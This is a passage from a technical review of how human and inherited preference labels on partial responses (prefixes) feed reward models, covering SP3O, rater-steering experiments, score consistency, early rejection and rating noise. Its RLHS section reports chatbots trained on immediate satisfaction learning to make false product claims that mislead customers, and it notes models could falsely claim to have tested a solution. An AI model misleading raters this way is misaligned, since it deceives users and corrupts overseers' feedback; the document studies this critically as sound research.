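Assmus and colleagues use a related score in SP3O, a method that trains an agent directly on comparisons of clips, without a reward model. They assume that raters forecast how *the agent in the clip* will carry on, and that the error in this forecast stays within a fixed bound. This seems more realistic than expecting raters to know the best possible decisions, because people can extrapolate from behavior they have just watched. It also specifies what raters are forecasting. For a prefix, the equivalent would be to tell raters to predict how the model that wrote it will finish it, rather than how they would finish it themselves.

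SP3O discounts later rewards, so the forecast counts for less as clips get longer. With a discount of 1% per step, an error in the forecast keeps 91% of its weight after a 10-step clip but only 37% after a 100-step clip. Very long clips cause other problems, and Assmus and colleagues found in theory and in a small experiment that a medium length works best. In their tests on simulated robots and on fine-tuning a language model, SP3O outperformed the other methods in most settings.

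### Why text is harder than a grid

Separating goals from beliefs would be useful for prefix labels. Suppose a rater dislikes answers that open with historical background because they expect the rest to ramble. If the model always gets to the point in the next paragraph, the low score reflects a wrong forecast rather than a dislike of the finished answer. A reward model that treats the score as a judgment of the text will learn to penalize a harmless opening. A reward model with a separate term for the forecast could in principle keep the rater's preferences and replace the forecast with a better one, for example by sampling completions.

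The grid argument does not work for prefixes. Forecasts cancel in a grid because different routes can end in the same cell, but two different prefixes never lead to the same text, so their forecasts never cancel. If raters always see a response from its first word, and $V$ can depend on everything written so far, then $V$ alone can explain any set of choices, with $r$ equal to zero everywhere. The choices therefore cannot be used to separate the raters' taste from their forecasts.

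Labels on finished responses contain no forecast about the rest of the text, because nothing follows them. If the same people labeled both prefixes and finished responses, researchers could learn what the raters value from the finished responses and treat the remaining differences in the prefix labels as forecasts. This is another reason to run such a study, which nobody seems to have done.

A researcher could also define the situation more coarsely, such as by the last paragraph plus a short summary of the rest, so that different responses can count as the same situation. But a reader who has found two mistakes in the opening will expect more mistakes even if the latest paragraph is flawless, so the forecast depends on details that the summary may leave out. Marklund and Van Roy mention a related extension, in which raters revise their beliefs about the environment as they watch.

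The theorem and the three scores also assume that reward adds up step by step. That is natural for a van's fuel costs, but the quality of an answer is rarely the sum of the quality of its sentences. For example, one fatal error can ruin a proof even if its other nine steps are good.

### Changing what people judge

Researchers can try to make people use a particular score, rather than work out which one they already use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this with the van game. The researchers showed people the partial return or regret of each clip, trained them to calculate one of the two, or changed only the wording of the question.

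The table gives the share of choices that agreed with each score. The first number in each cell is for a control group, and the second is for people the researchers steered toward that score.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to use the score | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
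| Trained people on the van game, then tested them on a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the score had a large effect, although nobody told participants to use it. Researchers could not display a score for real responses, because they would already have to know the true reward.

Training people worked nearly as well in the same game, but the result follows partly from the experiment's design. After training, people were asked which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest possible final score, instead of which path they preferred. The 75% therefore measures how well people can calculate these quantities, not how far their preferences moved. In training, people in the partial-return group also learned to ignore whether the van looked as if it might do better later.

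When people applied their training to a new game set in space, only the training on partial return carried over. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return (2.4 compared with 1.2 on a 7-point scale of difficulty) and were less confident that they could work out the score. But they agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8). They apparently thought regret was the right standard but found it hard to calculate.

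The wording of the question is the easiest thing to change when collecting prefix labels. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead raised agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not measurably change agreement with regret, possibly because people were already judging that way. In all four experiments, the control group's choices agreed with regret more often than with partial return. People seem to look ahead when given no instructions, and asking about immediate outcomes only partly stops them.

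Wording doesn't always have the intended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to focus on where the van ended up, luck included. Agreement with that standard hardly changed, from 67.8% to 69.4%, but the choices fitted regret, which leaves out luck, better than the control group's did, and this difference was statistically significant. When the question was about decision-making, agreement with regret was lower, at 61.2% compared with 65.9%, though chance could explain that difference.

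These results are less certain than the significance tests suggest. The tests for the wording experiment treat more than 400 choices per group as independent, but the choices came from nine people, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If two or three of the nine had understood the game differently, that could account for much of the 10-point effect.

Some wordings that the researchers considered but didn't use would suit text well, such as "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" One group of raters could say which prefix would be the better answer if it stopped there, while another group says which one they would rather see the model finish. If the two groups gave the same labels, this would suggest that raters ignore the difference between the questions.

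### Before and after the outcome is known

A forecast is only useful if the rater makes it independently of the system they are rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that give shopping advice in *RLHS*. A customer's satisfaction at the end of the chat depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation without improving the purchase.

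Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who thinks the chances are even expects a value of 0. If a chatbot claims that the television has 8K resolution, and the customer becomes 95% sure, the expected value rises to 0.9. Liang and colleagues call a rating based on this expectation *foresight* feedback. If the television doesn't have 8K resolution, its real value is −1 whatever the chatbot claimed. A customer who finds this out before rating the chat gives *hindsight* feedback. A chatbot trained on foresight feedback is rewarded for making the claim whether or not it is true.

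The researchers compared the two by training one version of Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, on judgments made right after the chat, and another on judgments made after a simulated customer had learned whether the purchase met their requirement. A larger Llama model made all these judgments. In a separate check, it chose the same shop as the majority of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, but with so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could still be about 70%.

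Then 200 participants tested the finished chatbots, half using each one. Each participant had one of ten shopping scenarios with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. They immediately rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

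| | Chatbot trained on foresight | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For buying a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

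People could not tell the two chatbots apart before they knew the outcome. Afterward, their ratings of the two differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. Their initial ratings correlated significantly with the value of the decision for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the one trained on foresight.

Unusually, this study had the same people rate the same thing before and after they learned how it ended. If their first ratings had been good forecasts, the average should not have changed. Participants were randomly assigned to the chatbots, and the average fell by 1.09 points for one chatbot and rose by 0.02 for the other. How stable a rating is therefore depends on the system being rated as well as on the raters. A pilot study might find that raters judge a model's prefixes well, but training the model on those judgments could teach it to write prefixes that mislead them.

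Some of the drop may come from the procedure, because the second rating measured long-term satisfaction, which differs slightly from satisfaction with the chat. People who bought nothing had no new information when they rated again, so the averages probably understate how much the buyers' opinions changed. The products also had hidden features that customers could learn about only from the chatbot, which makes deception easier than when raters can look up the answer.

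Prefixes can raise expectations in the same way. A model can open with "Here is a complete solution that I have tested" without having tested anything, and a rater who believes it will score that opening above a more modest one. Researchers could adapt the hindsight method by sampling several completions and showing them to the rater before asking about the prefix. The rater would then see whether a solution follows, but not necessarily whether it works. The completions come from the same model that wrote the opening, whereas Liang and colleagues' customers learned a fact about the product that the chatbot had no control over.

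## Reward models trained on prefixes or applied to them

Reward-guided search and early stopping need scores for unfinished text, but preference datasets contain almost no labels for it. Some developers therefore apply a reward model trained on finished responses to prefixes. Others train a reward model on prefixes that inherit the finished response's label, so every prefix of a winning response counts as a winner. Both methods provide evidence of how well a prefix predicts the finished response's label, although no person rates the prefixes themselves.

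### Scores that training leaves open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on finished responses can fit its training data perfectly and still give prefixes any scores at all, because the training restricts only the scores of finished responses. In their extreme example, every prefix scores 0 and the response gets its proper score only with the last token, so a search using this model would have no guidance until the response was finished.

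In practice, a reward model that has learned to score clear, polite answers highly will probably also score the first half of such an answer highly. But nothing in its training guarantees this, so researchers have to measure how well it holds.

### What inherited labels estimate

Rashid and colleagues train on inherited labels instead, using the ordinary training loss with the first $i$ tokens of each response in place of the whole, for every length $i$. They remark that people would find partial responses hard to compare, though they don't test this. They interpret the winning prefix only as the beginning of a response that won. With unlimited data, they prove, the learned scores satisfy

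$$\sigma\big(r(x,p_1) - r(x,p_2)\big) = P_{\text{data}}\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, p_1, p_2\big)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are responses in the dataset that begin with the prefixes $p_1$ and $p_2$. The difference between two scores therefore represents a win rate, which is how often responses that start one way beat responses that start the other way.

Strictly, this can't always hold, because one score per prefix can't reproduce every set of win rates, however large the network is. Suppose the completions of one prefix have qualities of 2, 4 and 9, those of a second have 1, 6 and 8, and those of a third have 3, 5 and 7. If the completions meet at random, the first prefix beats the second in five cases out of nine, the second beats the third in five out of nine, and the third beats the first in five out of nine. No three scores can rank the prefixes in a circle. (The best fit gives all three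 the same score, which is fair enough, since each averages 5.)

### A better opening with a lower score

A win rate can also rank two prefixes in the wrong order. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model trained on inherited labels can score a prefix of the best possible response below a prefix of a worse one. Their proof needs only four responses and three comparisons.

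Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast. Three toasts in the dataset open with the same joke and have qualities of 10, 5 and 5. A fourth opens with thanks to the guests and has a quality of 6. Raters compare each joke toast with the thanks toast once and always choose the better one.

| | Joke opening | Thanks opening | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the completions | 10, 5, 5 | 6 | |
| Best completion | 10 | 6 | Joke |
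| Average completion | 6.7 | 6 | Joke |
| Comparisons won | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Thanks |

The joke opening wins a third of the time, so its learned score is lower by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The theorem concerns only the best completion, but in this example the joke opening also has the better average, so the inherited labels are wrong about both its potential and its expected quality.

The result also depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. With the same toasts but two more comparisons in which the excellent joke toast beat the thanks toast, the joke opening would win three of five, and its score would be 0.41 higher than the other opening's instead of 0.69 lower. The continuation policy behind an inherited label is therefore whatever wrote the dataset, perhaps an older model or a mixture of models and people. The model now writing the toast may finish the joke much better or much worse.

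In real datasets, few prefixes longer than several words occur more than once, so a reward model has to generalize from similar openings. For example, it will learn roughly how often raters preferred toasts that open with a joke. This makes its scores less subject to chance than scores based on three comparisons, but they still depend on who wrote the toasts.

### The average ending or the best one

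Controlled decoding uses another substitute for prefix labels. It has the language model finish a prefix many times, scores the completions with an ordinary reward model and trains a second model to predict the average score. Rashid and colleagues also object to this method. In their example, one prefix leads with equal probability to a response with a reward of 6 or one with a reward of −6, and another always leads to a response with a reward of 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the method favors the second prefix, even though only the first can lead to the best response. They argue that a score meant to improve a language model should not depend on how well that model writes now.

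They propose to score a prefix by its best completion instead. Searching all completions is impossible, so they train the reward model to satisfy a condition that involves only the next token:

$$V(y_{1:i}) = \max_{y_{i+1}} V(y_{1:i+1})$$

Here $y_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens of a response and $V$ is the learned score. If the condition holds at every step, each prefix gets the score of the best response it could become.

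The average is still the right target if the language model continues the text without a search. The risky prefix is the better choice only if a search guides the rest of the writing and reaches the good ending more than 83% of the time. A good search might do that, but using the best-completion score means assuming that the search always reaches the good ending.

Over long texts, scoring prefixes by their best completion also stops separating good prefixes from bad ones, because almost any bad opening has an excellent completion in which the writer apologizes and starts again. Taking the maximum of uncertain estimates also tends to give a score that is too high. If ten continuations are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average, and the rule passes that overestimate back to earlier prefixes.

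### What score consistency demands

Xie and colleagues approach the problem through a property they call *score consistency*. A reward model has it if, whenever

$$r(x,y^1) \ge r(x,y^2), \quad \text{then} \quad r(x,y^1_{<t}) \ge r(x,y^2_{<t}) \ \text{ for every } t.$$

If one finished response scores higher than another, the reward model must score the first response's prefix at least as high as the second's at every point. The paper proves that a search guided by such a reward model can find the highest-scoring response, whether it chooses one token or one chunk at a time.

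The toasts show how strict this property is. The toast of quality 10 beats the one of quality 6, so the joke opening must score at least as high as the thanks opening. But the toast of quality 6 beats those of quality 5, so the reverse must also hold, and the two openings must have equal scores. In general, two openings must tie whenever their completions overlap in quality, as most do. A search may take the wrong branch at a tie, so the proof works only if every tie happens to break in favor of the best response.

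Their measurements use a looser test, which counts how often a reward model gives a higher score to the opening of the response that the original annotator preferred. On the Helpful-Harmless dataset, the reward model did so for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model can fail this test either because its ranking changes as more text arrives or because it disagreed with the annotator throughout, and the test doesn't distinguish the two.

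No reward model could get near 100% agreement with these labels, the ideal that Xie and colleagues say these rates are far from. People who judged finished responses from this dataset matched the original labels only 56% to 63% of the time, so a reward model that matches 60% after seeing 50 tokens isn't clearly doing badly.

### Inherited labels with a filter

Xie and colleagues' method, SP-PRM, starts with inherited labels and removes many of them. They cut each pair of responses at several random points, then use a second reward model, trained on finished responses, to score the two prefixes. If its ranking contradicts the inherited label, they discard that pair of prefixes. They give more weight to the remaining pairs with larger score gaps, so a pair with a gap of 4 counts nearly eight times as much as a pair with almost equal scores.

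To see what the filter contributes, they also trained on all the inherited labels. GPT-4 then compared responses written with each reward model's guidance with responses that the language model wrote alone. These are the percentages of wins and ties for one of the two language models:

| Search method | Original reward model | All inherited labels | Filtered labels (SP-PRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose every token greedily | 56.3 | 46.0 | 57.0 |
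| Choose among chunks of 30 tokens | 68.0 | 64.7 | 74.3 |
| Finish 64 responses and keep the best | 71.7 | 67.0 | 77.7 |

Across two language models and six search methods, training on all the inherited labels produced a lower rate than the original reward model in 11 of 12 comparisons. One output from this unfiltered training, a recipe for scrambled eggs, ended with "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." Training with the filter produced a higher rate than the original in 11 of 12 comparisons. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, but their consistent direction is harder to attribute to chance.

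This contradicts Rashid and colleagues (2024), who reported that a reward model trained on unfiltered inherited labels guided text generation better than an ordinary reward model did. The results may differ because Xie and colleagues started with reward models already trained on finished responses, so the extra training could have damaged the models' existing abilities.

The filter removes the cases in which one reward model's rating of the prefix conflicts with the label on the full response. It adds no human judgments of prefixes, which would be most useful in those cases.

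### A human preference without humans

Xie and colleagues also compared the inherited labels with what they call human preferences on the prefixes, though these came from GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rather than people. The two models' preferences agreed with the labels in fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50 tokens. The researchers conclude that forcing a reward model to be score-consistent may reduce how well it captures meaning, which is why they added the filter.

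The figure below 45% is strange, because random guessing would match half of the labels. Ties may explain it. The instructions allowed GPT-4 to answer that two prefixes were the same, which is bound to happen when both consist of a few tokens such as "I'm not sure what." The formula in the paper's appendix counts a tie as a disagreement, because it requires the winner's prefix to have the strictly higher score. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers scored GPT-4's ties, but if they followed this formula, a judge that tied slightly more than 10% of pairs and guessed on the rest would score below 45%.

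The same formula applies to the reward models, which always give identical openings the same score, so their 57% at 5 tokens may also be too low. Leaving out these ties would show how much of the improvement between 5 and 50 tokens comes from better judgment and how much from the openings no longer being identical.

GPT-4 may have judged how the text read so far, while the annotator had seen both endings. Even without ties, then, a low rate would not show that GPT-4 judged the prefixes badly.

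### Learning from the first 40 percent

Other experiments suggest that openings reveal a great deal. *Shallow Preference Signals* trained reward models on the beginnings of responses, with inherited labels, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The test responses were apparently complete. These are the percentages of correct choices after training on the Skywork preference dataset:

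| Text used for training | Overall | Chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full responses | 75.85 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 70.4 |
| First 50% | 75.88 | 73.2 | 80.7 | 77.7 |
| First 40% | 76.35 | 70.4 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| First 25% | 69.92 | 59.8 | 80.3 | 74.5 |

The overall figure hardly changes until the cut goes below 40%, but at 40%, accuracy is 10 points lower on chat and 11 points higher on reasoning. Accuracy on safety is nearly constant, probably because the first sentence of a response usually shows whether it will refuse a dangerous request.

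The gain on reasoning is puzzling, since mistakes in a solution often come late. Perhaps training on full responses taught the model to rely on something in their later parts, such as length or layout, that misleads it on the test. Training on half of each response raised accuracy on reasoning from 59.8% to 83.7% with the RLHFlow dataset, but lowered it slightly with UltraFeedback. These results don't show that the opening of a solution is enough to judge it.

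Language models tend to continue as they began, which could by itself make their openings informative. *Shallow Preference Signals* tested this with a dataset of human-written responses. Overall accuracy was 70.1% with full responses, 69.9% with the first 40% and 67.1% with the first quarter, so the effect isn't limited to machine-written text.

Very short openings lose information. On test pairs from UltraFeedback, average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 87% with the first 40%, 79.5% with the first 20% and 70.5% with the first 10%. When the researchers trained a chatbot directly on the cut responses, the first 40% improved it as much as full responses did, but the first 25% did not improve it.

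A reward model trained on prefixes could do well on RewardBench without being able to predict how a given response will turn out. It might have learned from openings what good writing looks like, which would help it judge complete responses. The paper's more direct test truncates the responses that a trained model has to compare. The model's agreement with the labels was already high for short openings and rose with length.

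Cutting by percentage also reveals how long the full response was. If two responses have 300 and 100 tokens, cutting each to its first 40% leaves 120 and 40. A model that has learned that longer responses tend to win can still use length to pick between them. Xie and colleagues cut both responses after the same number of tokens, which removes this clue and makes their task harder even when the amount of text is similar.

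### When a score predicts itself

Researchers who want to save compute by abandoning weak responses early have measured whether a reward model's score for a prefix predicts the *same* model's score for the completion. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential version of this approach, which starts far more responses than would fit in the computer's memory if all were completed. Each time memory runs short, the method scores the unfinished responses and drops the worst, for example the lower half.

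Sun and colleagues give the example of 1,000 responses to a request for help with robbing a bank account online. One response that began by refusing scored 2.92 after 256 tokens and 8.19 at the end, the highest final score. Another, which began to explain how hackers work, went from −1.88 to −0.50. Dropping every response that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have kept the highest-scoring response and saved about 85% of the tokens, but that threshold can't be known in advance. The request is also an easy case, because the refusal is visible at once. Sun and colleagues expect the correlation between partial and final scores to vary by prompt, and warn that a response may continue unexpectedly.

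For mathematical reasoning, *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) compared the score of a partial reasoning step with the score of the same step once complete. The correlation was above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. These correlations don't show whether the step leads to the right answer. Still, abandoning steps early reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without making the final answers worse.

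Part of any such correlation is automatic, because the completion contains the prefix. Cheshmi and colleagues offer a simple model of this. Suppose each token adds an independent random amount to the score. After $\tau$ of $L$ tokens, the partial and final scores then have the correlation

$$\rho = \sqrt{\tau / L}.$$

They use the formula to choose a stopping point. A correlation of 0.8, for example, requires 64% of the text. But the formula assumes that the first tokens contain no information about the later ones, so it also describes a scorer with no foresight and can serve as a baseline. Halfway through a step, such a scorer's partial score would account for 50% of the variance in its final score. For the two reward models that Cheshmi and colleagues tested, partial scores accounted for 63% and 72%, modestly better than the baseline.

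The same comparison makes the correlations in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* less impressive at the start and more impressive later. For responses in four equal blocks, the baseline is 0.50 after the first block and 0.87 after the third. The study found 0.51 and 0.97. (Reward models don't really add up scores token by token, so the baseline is only a rough guide.)

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* also found that candidates' scores vary most in the first block. The variance fell by nearly half by the second block and by more than 75% by the fourth. A search that tried many openings and few endings did better than one that spread the same number of attempts evenly, including on mathematics problems. However, candidates for the fourth block share the first three blocks, so their scores are bound to be similar. The result is a good reason to choose openings carefully, but it doesn't show that a score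 for an opening is accurate. According to the paper, a plot twist in a story or the last line of a program might matter more than the beginning.

### Where to stop reading

Where a prefix ends matters as well as its length. Cutting a response off mid-sentence can make a warning look like advice, and reward models trained on finished responses have had few examples of text that ends this way.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, let the language model find better places to stop. Within a phrase, the next token is usually easy to predict. At the start of a new thought, many tokens are possible. The method therefore calculates the entropy of the next token,

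$$\mathcal{H}(t) = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary and $\pi$ is the language model. When the entropy passes a threshold, the text so far counts as a complete segment. For one model the threshold was 3.0, which with natural logarithms is the uncertainty of choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers recommend a setting that divides a response into 5 to 10 segments.

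On the Helpful-Harmless dataset, reward models chose the preferred response more accurately at these boundaries than after fixed numbers of tokens, and their scores correlated more strongly with their scores for the full responses. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* replies that fixed-size blocks are good enough and require less computation. It relies on the correlations above, which come from longer blocks of text, where an awkward ending should matter less than it does after five tokens.

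Li and colleagues go further and suggest that an ordinary reward model's score at such boundaries approximates the expected final score. A high correlation between partial and final scores can't establish this, because it would be just as high if every partial score were 5 points too low. They also observed that longer prefixes score higher on average. Expected final scores would not rise on average, because the earlier scores would already include any expected increase. The refusal in the hacking example gained more than 5 points after its 256th token, which suggests that reward models give text lower scores for being unfinished.

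Stopping at the end of a thought makes the text so far clear, but it doesn't make the continuation more certain. High entropy means the language model could continue in many ways, though they may all be equally good. Stopping there should therefore help most with judging the quality of the text so far. It should also help human raters, who would not have to guess how a sentence ends before judging it.

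### Putting the results on one scale

A correlation of 0.51 and an agreement rate of 57% sound like a moderate success and a near failure, but they can describe the same reward model. If two scores follow a normal distribution and have correlation $\rho$, a random pair of responses keeps its order with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

For a correlation of 0.51 this is 67%. Now suppose that the reward model's ranking of *finished* responses matches the human label in 70% of pairs, and that the two kinds of mismatch are unrelated. The ranking of the prefixes will match the label when both steps are right or both are wrong:

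$$0.67 \times 0.70 + 0.33 \times 0.30 \approx 0.57.$$

The 70% is invented, and the first block contains more than 5 tokens, so the exact match with Xie and colleagues' figure is a coincidence. But the calculation shows why it is much easier for a reward model to predict its own later score than a human label. Even a perfect forecast of the final score would match the label in only 70% of pairs.

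The remaining differences mostly come from length and task. Five tokens may contain little more than a greeting, while the first 40% of a response often contains the main answer. A refusal, a hostile tone or a decision to answer the wrong question appears early, but a calculation can go wrong in the last line. A partial reasoning step also leaves less text to predict than a partial response. These results are compatible with openings being very informative on average but misleading in a large minority of pairs.

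### Predicting a label is not judging an opening

A reward model trained on inherited labels learns which openings belonged to winning responses, and it can use any clue in the dataset. Suppose a dataset compares two chatbots, the better one wins 70% of the time, and only the weaker one begins responses with "Great question!" When that phrase appears, the reward model can pick the winner 70% of the time just by choosing the other response. People who see the same two openings might split evenly or prefer the friendlier one. That would not be a mistake, because they have not seen the thousands of comparisons that connect the phrase with worse endings.

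Human raters can also use knowledge that the reward model lacks. A pharmacist may recognize a dangerous dose in the second sentence even if most responses with similar openings were preferred. If the original annotators missed the dose, the pharmacist's judgment is marked wrong when compared with the label inherited from the full response. Training on such labels carries over every error the annotators made and adds new errors where they correctly preferred a whole response but its opening was not the better one.

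A reward model could therefore predict the labels well from openings that people cannot judge, especially if some annotators chose before reading to the end. People could also agree about which opening is better while a reward model fails to predict which response won.

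## How rating errors on prefixes would carry into a reward model

If developers trained a reward model on people's labels of prefixes, some of those labels would be wrong. The damage would depend on how many were wrong, but even more on whether different raters made the same mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured these error rates for prefixes of model responses, so the next three calculations use illustrative rates.

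### Labels reversed at random

A tired rater sometimes clicks on the wrong prefix. If such slips reverse a fraction $e$ of the labels, whatever the prefixes are like, a true preference of $p$ appears in the data as

$$p' = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p.$$

Suppose that 80% of careful raters would prefer prefix A to prefix B, and that rating errors reverse a fifth of the labels at random. A then wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of comparisons A wins, so the errors shrink the gap from 1.39 to 0.75. A still scores higher, as it would at any error rate below one half.

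The main effect of the slips is that developers need more labels. With five labels for this pair, a majority favors A 94% of the time without slips and 81% of the time with them. Getting back to 94% takes about 17 labels. The slips also limit how large a reward gap the labels can show. Even a prefix that everyone prefers wins only 80% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39.

Experiments on finished responses fit this picture. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets. Reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, and their predicted preferences moved toward 50%. The 79% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model with 70% accuracy would keep 71% of it by guessing. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Learning followed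 the same trend as before, but the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

Real slips are probably more common when two texts are close in quality, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators this way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a similar effect by halving every score gap, so that a labeler who was right 90% of the time is right 75%. Halving the gap lowers the 80% preference for A to 67%, almost the same as the random slips do. But it lowers a 99% preference only to 91%, whereas the slips would lower it to 79%.

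Both versions treat the minority as mistaken, but most of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined had causes other than error, such as different preferences about length. If a fifth of raters choose B because they like short answers, the 80% figure contains no error to correct.

### A bias that raters share

Suppose A opens cautiously, with "That depends on which other medicines you take," and deserves to score 0.5 higher than B, which opens with a confident recommendation. If raters mark down cautious openings by 0.8, they choose as if A scored 0.3 lower than B (0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3). B, the worse prefix, then wins 57% of the comparisons instead of 38%.

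Collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to choose B, the wrong prefix. A majority of 25 raters would choose B about 77% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 would choose it almost every time. Checking agreement between raters would not reveal the bias, because two raters would choose the same prefix 53% of the time without it and 51% of the time with it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that if something pushes most raters' judgments in one direction, averaging doesn't remove the shift, even when the raters work independently. They discuss strain from annotation work as the cause, not unfinished outputs. They propose an audit but have not yet measured the effect.

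The evidence for a bias against caution is stronger, though it also comes from finished responses. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters in preference datasets were biased against hedged wording, and that reward models also scored it low. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. However, in a dataset that GPT-4V had rated, *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counted 1.48 times as many hedges in the preferred responses as in the rejected ones, among pairs of similar length. Replacing human raters with a model might therefore replace a bias against hedging with a bias toward it.

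Rating prefixes could worsen a bias against caution, because the text may stop before the reason for the caution appears. Training can also exaggerate a bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced several stylistic biases to the data used to train reward models, and found that preference models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations on pairs built to expose those biases.

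### Several choices in a row

A search uses the reward model repeatedly, so its errors can add up. Suppose that the reward model picks the better of two continuations with probability 0.68, and that a response involves five such choices. If the choices are independent, all five are right with probability

$$0.68^5 \approx 0.15.$$

(The 0.68 is the reward model's own accuracy here. Training on labels that are right 68% of the time can produce a more accurate model, because random slips average out.)

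The errors are probably not independent. A reward model that underrates cautious continuations will make the same mistake wherever one is the better choice. In the extreme case, it gets all five choices right for 68% of prompts and all five wrong for the rest. The chance of a perfect run is then 68%, compared with 15% if errors were independent, although the average is 3.4 correct choices out of five in both cases. Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) compares step-by-step checking with imitation learning, in which an early error can lead a system into situations that its training didn't cover.

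A wrong choice also doesn't always spoil the response, because the language model may correct itself later, or the two continuations may have been nearly as good as each other. If half of all wrong choices are harmless, each choice has an 84% chance of doing no harm, and there is a 42% chance that none of the five does. Deleting text helps too. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025), a language model that continued from points where it tended to make an error finished correctly 33% of the time, compared with 79% when it first erased eight tokens and wrote them again.

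Small scoring errors can add up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where any string without a *c* is acceptable. With correct scores, the system would choose *a* and *b* equally often. If the score is 10% too high for every prefix ending in *a*, it chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. That produces about two extra *a*'s in 100 letters, too few to notice, but about 238 in 10,000 letters, almost five standard deviations above the expected number. Every string is still acceptable, but the system no longer produces *a* and *b* in the right proportions.

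As a remedy, Rohatgi and colleagues let the system sometimes delete its latest piece of text, with a probability that depends on the scores. They prove that the system then produces finished texts with the right probabilities, provided that the errors in the prefix scores stay within a limit and the scores for finished texts are exact. The method takes more computing time, which in their analysis grows roughly with the cube of the number of pieces, though a known modification reduces this to the square.

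### When a different model writes the rest

A label that forecasts the ending can become wrong without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose a model can begin a proof with a routine method or a clever one, and that these are its chances of finishing correctly before and after an upgrade:

| | Routine opening | Clever opening | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 30% | Routine |
| New model | 90% | 95% | Clever |

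Raters who knew the old model well would prefer the routine opening, and a reward model trained on their labels would keep steering the new model away from its better option. Training on such labels also changes the model, so the labels start to go out of date as soon as developers use them.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. Let $r$ be the score of a prefix, $q^{\text{old}}$ the chance of success when the model behind the labels continues it, and $q^{\text{new}}$ the chance when the current model does. Then

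$$r - q^{\text{new}} = (r - q^{\text{old}}) + (q^{\text{old}} - q^{\text{new}}).$$

More or better labels can shrink the first term but not the second. When Qiao and colleagues had a weak model continue the prefixes, the scores were too high on average.

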